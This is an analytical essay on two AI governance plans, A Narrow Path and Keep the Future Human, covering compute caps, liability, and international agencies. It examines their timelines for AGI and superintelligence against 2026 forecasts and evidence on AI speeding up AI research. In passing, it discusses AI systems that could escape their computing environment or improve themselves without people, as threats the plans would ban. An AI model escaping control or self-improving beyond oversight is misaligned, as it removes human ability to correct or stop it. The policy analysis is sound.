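# Timeline premises of A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human

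## What are the two plans and what do they ask for?

Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do all the intellectual work people do, and some aim to go well beyond that. A number of people who study the risks want governments to rule this out, at least for now, and have written fairly detailed plans for how that could work. Two of these plans appeared in October 2024 and March 2025.

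The earlier plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), came from ControlAI, a non-profit that works on security risks from advanced AI and presses governments to act on them. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, wrote it for policymakers with Dave Kasten and Tolga. They assume that AI could drive humanity extinct, and look for a response that would solve the problem for at least twenty years and leave a stable world afterwards. They wrote that they made the plan because they had found no other that did this.

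The later plan, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), is an essay for general readers as well as officials, and its first third explains how AI works. Anthony Aguirre is a physics professor and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He was the institute's executive director when the essay came out, but his acknowledgments say that it reflects his own opinions and is not the institute's official position, though he adds that the two are compatible. The institute is therefore not committed to details such as the essay's numerical limits on computing. He has since continued the argument in an essay series called A Better Path for AI, which he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

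The two sets of authors are connected. Miotti explained his plan at length on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, and Aguirre endorses that plan in his essay. Their agreement on the main points is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can, on its own, perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, and can learn new skills and apply them in new fields. He reads the initials as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the danger comes from combining them. Existing software lacks at least one of these properties, as with a chess program that is intelligent but narrow, or a chatbot that is general but mostly waits for instructions. He thinks software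 has so far not replaced people wholesale because people have all three. The bar for AGI is high, since no single person is an expert at everything. He compares full AGI to a large group of top experts merged into one mind.

Superintelligence goes beyond that. Aguirre defines it as AI that far surpasses people in every domain and outperforms even their combined expertise. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Miotti similarly describes it as AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks and, in many cases, smarter than all of them together.

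Miotti and his colleagues name superintelligence as the thing to prevent, while Aguirre names both AGI and superintelligence. But their targets are closer than these terms suggest. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House office then preparing an American AI strategy, includes a ban on any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. That ban would cover Aguirre's full AGI, which he treats as another name for super-human general-purpose AI. A forecast for AGI is still not a forecast for superintelligence, so it matters which of the two an author is predicting.

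Both plans rely heavily on "compute", the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. Aguirre estimates that training models such as GPT-4 took around 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Everyone on Earth, each doing one sum every five seconds, would need about a billion years to do that many. Calculation on that scale needs scarce, expensive chips from a handful of manufacturers, so Aguirre and Miotti both compare compute to uranium, a physical ingredient that inspectors can track.

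### A Narrow Path: three phases

ControlAI's plan, A Narrow Path, has three phases, numbered from zero. Phase 0, called Safety, consists of laws and institutions that individual countries should put in place immediately. According to the plan, these measures would stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the next twenty years if governments carry them out properly.

The core of Phase 0 is a short list of prohibitions. Developers may not use AI to improve AI, or build systems able to break out of their computing environment. Miotti regards these two rules as foundational, because a system that could upgrade itself or escape would undo every other limit. Developers also may not build "unbounded" systems, meaning ones whose abilities they cannot state in advance. Miotti wants them to know what an AI can do the way an engineer knows how many cars a bridge will bear before anyone drives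 on it. Developers can already meet that standard for a network that only reads cancer scans but not yet for a general chatbot, though he thinks it possible in principle. For instance, a developer might show that a model had seen no chemistry in training and so could not help make a chemical weapon.

The rule against AI improving AI is the most contested of these. To avoid covering ordinary programming, Miotti and his colleagues limit it to "found systems", their term for systems that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. In a comment on their summary of *A Narrow Path*, one reader objected that this description fits nearly every useful AI system of the day, including ChatGPT, and so leaves the rule onerous. The objection has some force, because although the rule would not outlaw ChatGPT, it would restrict how AI developers could use it at work. In Miotti's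 two clear cases, the rule would forbid one generation of a model from giving considerable help in building the next, and would allow an AI tool to transcribe a developers' meeting. He admits there is a spectrum between them and would leave the hard cases to the courts.

Licensing is the last part of the national regime. ControlAI's submission to the White House lists three licences, which a new regulator would issue to developers training models above a set amount of compute, to large data centres and cloud providers, and to firms building applications on licensed models. Because compute is only a proxy for ability, Miotti adds a second trigger on the podcast. Testers would compare AI systems with human remote workers on the same tasks, and a system that did better would be treated as having crossed the compute threshold, however little compute it had used.

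Phase 1, Stability, takes the regime abroad, because a national ban will not last if rival countries ignore it. The authors propose two main bodies:

- An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would monitor stocks of compute, check that each member country enforces the safety conditions and runs its own licensing, and help countries verify one another's conduct.
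- GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, a joint laboratory under security of the kind states apply to military secrets. Its researchers could do more advanced work than private companies may, and member countries would share the results once the laboratory had proved them safe.

GUARD is partly an incentive for governments to cooperate. A government that worries about falling behind gets a share in the most powerful AI that anyone may lawfully build, in return for not racing to build it alone. Miotti concedes that some results would still be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the laboratory might release some of these only to member governments.

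In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would work out how to measure and predict intelligence, roughly as physicists once learned to measure temperature, and engineers would use that knowledge to design AI that is safe from the start. The intended product is "transformative AI under human control", which Miotti explicitly describes as a tool, not superintelligence.

### Keep the Future Human: four measures

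Aguirre calls his proposal "closing the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He builds it from four measures, and they do different jobs.

The first measure is compute accounting. A standards body would set a method for counting the compute used for any AI system, and companies above a threshold would report their totals to a regulator. Companies could submit good-faith quarterly estimates at first, but later the chips would produce cryptographic proof of the amounts. Accounting wouldn't restrict anyone, but the other measures depend on it.

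The second is a pair of hard caps, one on the total compute that goes into a model's output (starting at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any model had used when Aguirre wrote) and one on the speed at which a model runs. The caps are meant chiefly to block superintelligence. He doubts that they would also stop AGI, because a limit loose enough to allow today's useful systems might also allow a dangerous one.

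For AGI, *Keep the Future Human* relies on liability. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so they would answer for any harm even if a victim couldn't prove carelessness. American law already applies this standard to explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone who helped produce the system would be responsible, and they would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives could face personal and even criminal penalties for gross negligence, and judges could order a dangerous project to halt. A developer could qualify for ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or small, or that it comes with strong guarantees of safety and control. Aguirre hopes companies will calculate their potential liability and decide not to build full AGI until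 they can make it trustworthy. He proposes liability partly because legislators can clarify it quickly, without first writing detailed technical standards.

Regulation, the fourth measure, would take over as it matures. Aguirre sorts systems into tiers by how many of the three properties they have in strong form:

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
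| One property | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two properties | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three (AGI) | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus requirements such as an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Any system above either cap | Forbidden until countries agree to lift the cap | The same |

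A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of serious harm stays below an agreed level. The fourth row qualifies the slogan about closing the Gates. Aguirre would allow AGI below the caps if its developer gave guarantees that no developer can give now, so the Gate would stay closed in practice until someone met the standard.

Like A Narrow Path, Keep the Future Human ends its plan with an international agency modeled on the one for nuclear technology. The United States would move first, with a pause and then domestic oversight, and would negotiate an agreement with China and the other countries able to make advanced chips.

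In a footnote, Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as more centralised than his own plan, since it would send all frontier AI development through one international entity, and as relying on categorical prohibitions where he prefers graduated restrictions. He endorses it, but judges that "it will take even more political will and coordination" than his. That is a fair assessment of his first steps, which need only one government and use liability law, which legislatures already know well. The difference is smaller in the later steps, because a worldwide cap also requires Washington and Beijing to agree and to accept verification, and Aguirre himself calls political and social will the missing ingredient.

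### What would stay legal

Neither plan would halt all AI development. ControlAI told the White House that narrow or "tool" AI could serve purposes from cancer research to national security, and Miotti expects AI to automate most labour and society to change enormously over the twenty years, even without superintelligence. Aguirre's "Tool AI" includes general systems of about human ability and narrow systems that may be far better than people at one task, provided that humans keep guaranteed control. His examples of safe narrow systems include the Go-playing program AlphaGo. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, which is far below any cap.

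The two plans differ somewhat about the distant future. Miotti and his colleagues aim for controlled transformative AI and describe no later stage in which anyone builds superintelligence. Aguirre writes that humanity might one day choose to build a controllable AGI, or even decide that machines would run the world better, so long as it chooses with deep scientific understanding and after a worldwide discussion.

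### Three different lengths of time

Arguments about these plans often confuse three quantities: when a danger will arrive, when protection must be in place, and how long the protection must last. Suppose a river is rising toward a town. A forecast of when the water will reach the first houses if nobody acts lets the town work out the latest time a barrier must be standing. How long the barrier must stand depends on how slowly the river falls, or on how long residents need to raise their houses above the water.

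For AI, the forecast is an estimate of when somebody would build AGI or superintelligence if development continued on its present course. ControlAI's estimate for superintelligence is three to fifteen years from 2024, and Aguirre expects AGI within years, not decades. The start deadline is the latest date a halt can take effect and still come before arrival. Since the estimate is a range, a cautious government would count back from its early end. The holding period is how long the halt lasts. Miotti and his colleagues set it at twenty years or more, largely because governments and scientists work slowly. Aguirre sets no fixed length, and under his plan the compute caps stay until the countries that agreed to them judge it safe to raise them, for example because developers can offer provable guarantees. Those countries may also lower the caps if better methods make a given amount of compute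 more dangerous.

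## When do the plans say superintelligence could arrive, and on what evidence?

Both plans take their arrival estimates largely from other people. A Narrow Path gives a window for superintelligence that relies on AI company leaders' 2024 predictions. Keep the Future Human relies on forecasts of AGI and adds an argument about which human abilities AI still lacked.

### A Narrow Path: three to fifteen years

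Three to fifteen years from October 2024 is late 2027 to late 2039. Miotti explained both ends of the range on the Future of Life Institute podcast. The near end reflects estimates by people in the field, such as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, whose recent blog post Miotti took to mean about three years or a bit more. The far end allows for scaling (improving AI by training it with ever more compute) slowing down or no longer working. In that case, Miotti expects better algorithms and other advances to keep producing gains over the fifteen years.

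He has good examples of such gains. Models improved a lot on the same compute when developers adopted the "Chinchilla" findings, a revised rule for how model size and training data should grow together. OpenAI's o1, then new, did better by using more compute while answering. These cases make it plausible that progress would continue if scaling slowed, but they don't explain why the limit should be fifteen years rather than ten or thirty.

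Altman's post is weaker support for the near end of Miotti's window than Miotti suggested. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" and that it might take longer. Three thousand days is more than eight years, which is close to the middle of the window.

Miotti also gives no probabilities for the window, so a reader can't tell whether he thought 2027 was a remote possibility or a likely date. He says nobody can predict AI precisely without the science of intelligence that his plan leaves to Phase 2. Developers know that ten times the compute will give a stronger model, but they can't say in advance at what point a model will code or persuade as well as a person. He therefore puts little weight on the exact date.

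*A Narrow Path* claims in its introduction that AI companies publicly treat superintelligence as a question of "when" and not "if". One reader checked the two sources cited for this claim and found them full of hedges such as "possibility" and "could arrive". The author of one source was chief of staff to the head of the AI company Anthropic, but she wrote it in a personal capacity. Another reader accepted the claim about companies but noticed that the introduction gives no source for saying that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars.

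The objection about hedging is correct, so company statements can't establish that superintelligence is coming. The objection does less harm to the case for precaution, which only needs the companies to think superintelligence could come soon and to be spending money on it. In its follow-up campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI drops the range of years and simply asks what happens if somebody builds superintelligence "in the next few years".

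### Keep the Future Human: AGI within about five years

Thirteen months before *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre published an early version of the essay, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024). He wrote that AI better than people at intellectual work in general might be only a few years away, though nobody knew exactly how many. A footnote cited forecasts from Metaculus, a website he co-founded where members of the public forecast events. Its users gave even odds that a "weak" form of general intelligence would arrive between 2025 and 2031, and a "strong" form between 2026 and 2038.

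In March 2025, Aguirre cited forecasters who gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. The 50% estimates correspond to dates between early 2027 and early 2030.

A year later, the earlier date in the estimate had slipped by a year, so it was about as far away as before. A 50% chance of arrival between two dates normally leaves a 25% chance of arrival before the earlier one. Metaculus users in February 2024 were therefore also giving AGI about a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years, depending on the definition. The delay is only weak evidence that the forecasters expected AGI too soon, because an event with a 25% chance usually doesn't happen.

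Aguirre's own confidence grew over the same period, and a table in both versions shows by how much. It lists abilities in which the AI systems of the day fell short of people. For each, he guesses how likely developers are to get AI to human level by scaling up current techniques, by combining them with other known techniques, or by inventing new ones. The numbers below are his percentages for those three routes, in that order.

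| Ability | February 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through many steps | 40/50/10 | 95/5/5 |
| Planning | 30/65/5 | 10/85/5 |
| Truth-grounding (not making things up) | 30/65/5 | 30/65/5 |
| Agency (acting in pursuit of goals) | 5/90/5 | 5/90/5 |
| Embodied intelligence (acting in the physical world) | 5/85/10 | 5/85/10 |
| Originality | 60/30/20 | 50/40/10 |
| Abstraction | 30/40/30 | 30/50/20 |
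| World model (an updated picture of how things work) | 20/50/30 | 20/50/30 |
| Sentience | 5/5/90 | 5/10/85 |

Aguirre concluded in 2025 that AI was "quite on-track" to pass human intelligence broadly with existing or known techniques. Of the thirteen abilities with percentages in both versions of his estimates, he lowered the chance that new techniques would be necessary for seven and raised it for none. The largest change is in reasoning, which he regarded as essentially solved by 2025, after developers trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. The percentages for two abilities add up to more than 100, apparently by mistake.

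The table supports this less firmly than it seems to. It has no dates, so an 85% chance that known techniques will produce good planning is compatible with one year of work or with fifteen. The three numbers are also meant to add up to 100, which leaves no room for the possibility that AI never reaches human level at something. And AGI needs nearly all the abilities together. If they were independent, multiplying the percentages, excluding sentience, would give only about a 15% chance that developers could reach them all without a new technique. If they rose and fell together perfectly, the chance would be about 70%, the figure for the world model, which is the hardest ability.

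Aguirre says that progress in one of these abilities usually brings progress in others, which pushes the answer towards the higher number. He also argues that AI can speed up AI research without having all of them, and that companies are making a huge effort, spending several times what the Apollo programme cost and employing thousands of the best technical people in the world. He acknowledges that researchers made similar promises in the 1960s and 1980s and failed to keep them, but he thinks the present wave is different because AI already beats people in many areas and makes money. This is a reasonable case for not ruling out AGI by 2030, but it is one physicist's judgement about how hard the remaining problems are.

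### The further step from AGI to superintelligence

Miotti's window is for superintelligence, while Aguirre's figures are for AGI. Using Aguirre's figures to date superintelligence requires an assumption about how long after AGI it would arrive. If the gap is months, superintelligence might also arrive by 2030, but if it is decades, his figures are consistent with a much later date.

Aguirre expects the gap between AGI and superintelligence to be short, partly because software has advantages over people. A company could run as many copies of an AGI as its chips allowed, speed them up, and pass what one copy learned to the others. He suggests that superintelligence would, at minimum, look like a large number of well-coordinated AGIs, each better than the best human expert and a hundred times faster.

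His main reason is that AI helps to build better AI, a cycle he divides into stages by speed:

- Over years, success attracts investment, which pays for better chips and data centres.
- Over one to two years, human researchers with AI assistance develop a new generation of models. The complexity of training runs limits the pace.
- Over months, AI systems generate data on which to train later systems.
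- Over days or weeks, AI systems write tools and supporting software for themselves.
- Over hours to weeks, groups of AI systems might find better ways of working together.
- At an unknown speed, AGI improves itself without people.

In March 2025, Keep the Future Human said that the years-long and one-to-two-year stages were well under way and that AI systems were beginning to generate data and tools, but that they could not yet improve themselves without people.

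People who study AI forecasting call the strong version of this idea a software-only singularity. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes it in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast conversation. In this scenario, better AI uses a fixed amount of compute more efficiently for research, which produces still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it runs out. Ten years of progress might then take six months. This would require AI systems to get better at research faster than the remaining discoveries get harder to make. Otherwise the loop dies out, and superintelligence would require more chips. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) takes the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

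### What has happened since the plans appeared

The best outside evidence on the improvement cycle comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, staffing and training compute, reading employee surveys and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

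The speed-up estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times with models from other companies included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its team had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Still, the result fits the improvement cycle that Aguirre described.

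Companies also report growing use of AI in their own research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. By late 2026, Aguirre's 2025 description of model development as human-led research with AI assistance no longer fit all the work at the leading companies.

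Progress on the abilities in his table has been uneven:

**Reasoning.** Results in mathematics support Aguirre's view. As Patel recounts, the best models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

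Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees that AI has progressed more on work that is easy to check, such as finding counterexamples, but notes that it solved the prize problem without that kind of originality.

**Planning and agency.** Aguirre pointed out that a task of twenty steps succeeds only about half the time even if each step is 97% reliable, which is why long tasks are hard for AI. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster scores earlier predictions, reports that in May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish the children's video game Pokémon Red, after roughly 112,000 steps. This was an advance in persistence, though the model played slowly.

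Erdil told Patel that he expects AI to control robots well enough by 2027 to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. His prediction implies that even these jobs were not yet routine for robots in late 2026.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, took the other side of that debate. He accepts that current systems learn from data far less efficiently than one would want, but expects this weakness to disappear once AI automates research.

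Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. This makes it harder to estimate when AGI will arrive, and it gives some support to Miotti's complaint that nobody has a yardstick.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The Metaculus forecasts that Aguirre relied on in 2024 have since moved later. In late October 2025, Metaculus users answering *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a central estimate of June 2033 and a range from October 2028 to June 2045. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows September 2032. Both dates are later than the 2027 to 2030 halfway point in Keep the Future Human. Crowd estimates can also change a lot. According to The Decoder, Metaculus users at one time expected a weak human-like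 AI in January 2026, about 25 years sooner than they had predicted in early 2020.

Experts in a larger survey expect AGI later still. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). AI counted as AGI only if it outperformed a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it did happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, the end of Miotti's window for superintelligence.

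This is the strongest evidence against the plans' sense of urgency, but it should be discounted somewhat because the survey came before the events of the summer and autumn, and because the panel had already underestimated the pace of near-term progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, testers measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Software tasks are much narrower than the full range of office occupations, so the AGI forecast may not be off by as much.

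Kokotajlo and his colleagues follow the evidence more closely than most, and their dates have moved both earlier and later. Their scenario AI 2027 has AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers was late 2029, until *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028.

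After the Anthropic assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They acknowledge that their calculation depends on the Anthropic estimate, which has a wide margin of error.

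Other people's dates range from next year to mid-century. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, spoke to Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) relays the view of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Forecaster | What they are dating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
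| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Geoffrey Irving, June 2026 | Superintelligence | About two to three years, possibly 10 to 20 |
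| Metaculus users, March 2026 | The first general AI system | September 2032 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Part of the spread comes from the different milestones in the middle column. Superintelligence should come after full automation of AI research, and full automation of every job might come later still, because robots and factories take time to build.

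The rest of the disagreement is mostly about how likely a software-only singularity is. Erdil told Patel there was a 10 to 20% chance of one in the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough to call for a serious plan. For ControlAI's near date, that agreement matters more than whose median is right, since even a 10% chance of superintelligence before 2030 would be reason to prepare.

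Erdil was already cautious about the rest of the economy in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, where his median estimate for when American economic growth would exceed 5% a year was 2055 to 2060. This is a different measure from full automation. He pointed to slow progress in agency, common sense and routine physical work, and argued that skills that took evolution a very long time to produce may be much harder to engineer than mathematics or coding. Several of these abilities correspond to the rows in Aguirre's table where scaling alone has the lowest odds.

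It is also unclear how far success on checkable problems carries over to other problems. Patel, who earlier in 2026 would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, thinks AI research is especially well suited to current AI. Mathematicians value new concepts more than answers to long lists of questions, whereas AI companies mostly care whether a new training recipe works, and a machine can try recipes tirelessly. But the most important tests in AI research are large training runs, which are slow and expensive, so a machine can't check every idea as easily as it checks a proof. Irving told Reed that his largest uncertainty was whether AI would stay much worse at "fuzzy" tasks that need judgement and long-term planning. He thinks people make too much of this possible bottleneck, but it is why he allows for a timeline of 10 to 20 years.

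Others doubt that fast progress in the laboratory means fast change outside it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they had to reorganise their work around it. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs groups them with the economist Daron Acemoglu as "the patient". *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 conference talk from AI as Normal Technology, defends the framework on the condition that no discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, intervenes.

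The condition matters a great deal because Aguirre expects self-improvement to lead from AGI to superintelligence. Irving, who expects superintelligence soon, agrees that businesses have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and thinks they could keep finding new uses for ten years if development stopped. Slow adoption by hospitals, factories and law firms would delay AI's effect on the economy, but runaway self-improvement requires only that AI companies adopt their own products, and Anthropic's figures suggest that they can do so within months.

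## How long do they want it held off, and why that long?

Forecasts help governments decide how soon to act, but they don't settle how long a ban should last. ControlAI proposes twenty years. Aguirre doesn't set a length, but describes what people would have to know and agree on before going further.

### What the twenty years mean

Miotti and colleagues write that Phase 0 should prevent "anyone" from developing superintelligence for twenty years "with correct execution", which is a claim about how strong its measures are. Their stated aim is "at least" twenty years, so the figure is a minimum. Their summary contains no provision for the ban to expire, and Phase 2 ends with AI that people control as a tool. Calling the plan a twenty-year pause is therefore misleading, because it suggests that ControlAI wants somebody to build superintelligence in the 2040s.

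Twenty years from October 2024 would run until late 2044, about five years after the authors' own window for superintelligence ends. But the period starts only when the measures take effect. If governments had them all in force by 2028, it would last until 2048.

The proviso about correct execution covers a lot. Phase 0 consists of national laws, but "anyone" includes developers in countries that never pass them. A Narrow Path relies on Phase 1 to stop the measures from collapsing under rivalry between states, so Phase 0 can last twenty years only if Phase 1 succeeds early. The proviso also makes the claim hard to refute, because if somebody built superintelligence in the eighth year, a defender could always blame poor execution. The twenty-year figure is more useful as a design standard that critics can apply in advance, which is how Miotti uses it.

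### Why not five years, or fifty?

Gus Docker asked Miotti about the twenty-year figure on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Miotti first said that choosing a number imposes discipline. Policy ideas often stay vague, he said, and people back them out of a general feeling that they would help. Choosing a number meant the authors had to ask whether they really expected the whole package to stop superintelligence for twenty years. He compared this to working through a mathematical proof.

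A reader who replied to the summary by Miotti and colleagues thought the plan's main weakness was algorithmic progress, which governments can't easily block by regulating and monitoring large data centres. That weakness might hardly matter over two years, but over twenty, better algorithms might let a small cluster of chips do what now takes a huge one. Miotti proposed his comparison between AI systems and remote workers partly to catch such cases.

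Any number would impose this discipline, so the choice of twenty needs other reasons. Miotti's next reason was that governments are slow. He knew people who thought twenty years too long and others who thought it too short, and said those who know how long it takes to build institutions and new sciences tend to think it might be too short. He also thought a determined effort could finish sooner. It would have to create international institutions, get strong safety policies adopted in every major AI country, coordinate them globally and lay the scientific foundations for safe transformative AI.

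He kept the longer figure as a margin for error. People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy), and getting many governments to agree is especially slow. He added that the world must not miss this deadline. If he is right about the danger, a generous margin makes sense, because finishing late could be fatal, and if the work finished early, the remaining wait would only delay some benefits.

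Docker then suggested that, in principle, nobody should build superintelligence until it can be understood and aligned, and that twenty years gives people something to rally around. Miotti agreed, so the twenty-year figure partly stands in for that condition.

Miotti never said how long each piece of work should take or how much of the twenty years is margin. The history of nuclear control, his main model, gives the figure some support. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries accept the agency's inspections, took effect in 1970. That process took over sixteen years even though the governments involved already feared the weapons, so twenty years is a moderate allowance for building the institutions alone.

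### What has to be finished in that time

Miotti's reasons imply four pieces of work:

- **National rules:** the prohibitions and licences of Phase 0, in every country with major AI developers.
- **A stable international system:** an agency that monitors compute, a joint laboratory, and enough benefits for members that rivals don't leave.
- **A way to measure intelligence:** one good enough to predict what an AI system will be able to do before anyone builds it.
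- **AI with provable limits:** systems whose developers can show in advance what they will not do.

It isn't obvious that all four belong inside the twenty years. On the podcast, Miotti gave Phase 0 a twenty-year goal and said that "beyond that" the world would face international competition. Taken literally, this puts the international system after the twenty years. But in his reasons for choosing twenty years, he includes both the international institutions and the scientific foundations as work for that period. The written summary gives no dates for Phases 1 and 2, although it presents Phase 2 as something people can concentrate on once the international system is stable. The most sensible reading is that the phases overlap, and that the twenty years cover building Phase 1 and at least the foundations of Phase 2. Transformative AI might come later.

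The period begins only once national rules are in force, so those rules can't determine its length. The international system can't determine it either. That system has to exist early, or competition will wear down the national rules, and it then has to last indefinitely. The length must therefore depend on the two scientific tasks.

Miotti models a science of intelligence on the study of temperature. Early experimenters put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and noted the difference, and a clear measure came only a few centuries ago. For AI, he would start from his comparison with remote workers and build a theory from the results. With a mature theory, governments could work out roughly where AI becomes superintelligent, subtract a safety margin as engineers do, and allow everything below that line. The twenty years would give time to develop that theory. Blunt rules, such as limits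 on compute, have to hold until a measured limit can replace them.

Docker objected that engineers often build a technology before anyone has a theory of it, as with the steam engine. Miotti replied that companies can build AI without a theory, and already do, but can't make it safe that way. Other people can learn from a factory explosion, but there might be nobody left to learn from a failure that affects all of humanity. That is a reason to develop the theory first, but Docker's example suggests it could take a long time, since physicists worked out thermodynamics more than a century after the first commercial steam engines. A science of intelligence might come much faster, but Miotti offers no evidence that twenty years would be enough.

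Miotti looks to formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that software meets a specification, to prove limits on AI. He says they have used it for some military helicopter and nuclear software. It is slow and expensive, so he would begin with core components and with proofs that rely on stated assumptions, such as the AI having limited compute and no internet access. He expected narrow AI to speed this up, and pointed to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system. AI's progress in mathematics since then supports that expectation. However, a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. Programmers can state precisely that a program never reads a forbidden part of memory, but nobody knows how to state as precisely that an AI system will never help anyone make a weapon. Better theorem-proving doesn't remove that difficulty.

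Miotti's emphasis on slow governments therefore fits the parts of the plan that must finish early, but the length of the wait depends more on research, which is much harder to schedule. By his reasoning, the ban should continue if the science isn't ready after twenty years.

### Keep the Future Human: conditions without a date

Aguirre's plan has no equivalent of the twenty years. The sample rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* make it illegal to train or release a system above either compute cap "pending international agreed lift of compute cap". An international agency would discuss the limits with the countries that signed the agreement, which would then make them law. The agency could raise the caps if it judged this safe and advisable, and the *Appendixes* give "the level of provable safety guarantees" as an example of the standard.

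*Keep the Future Human* sets further conditions for any later step. *How to not build AGI*, the chapter with Aguirre's main policy proposals, requires scientific understanding and a global discussion. The executive summary adds the capacity to govern such systems, and the final chapter, *The choice before us*, adds strong safety guarantees.

Of these conditions, only the safety guarantee appears in the sample rules. No institution has the job of holding the global discussion or deciding when scientific understanding is deep enough, so the agency could raise the caps without either. Governments could fix this gap by adding the missing conditions to the treaty.

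AGI below the caps could be allowed again by a different route, because Aguirre leaves approval of its developer's safety plan to a national authority. He wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build systems that are more than tools, but one government could allow AGI without any other country's agreement if a developer's safety plan convinced it. He may think the technical standard is high enough to make this unlikely.

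The early steps of the plan could also lapse for political reasons. In the first step, the American government asks companies to pause training runs above the cap and urges other countries to do the same. The sample text includes a warning to those countries that the United States may lift its pause if they don't comply. The threat gives them a reason to cooperate, but the pause could also end because China refused, even if nobody had learned anything new about safety.

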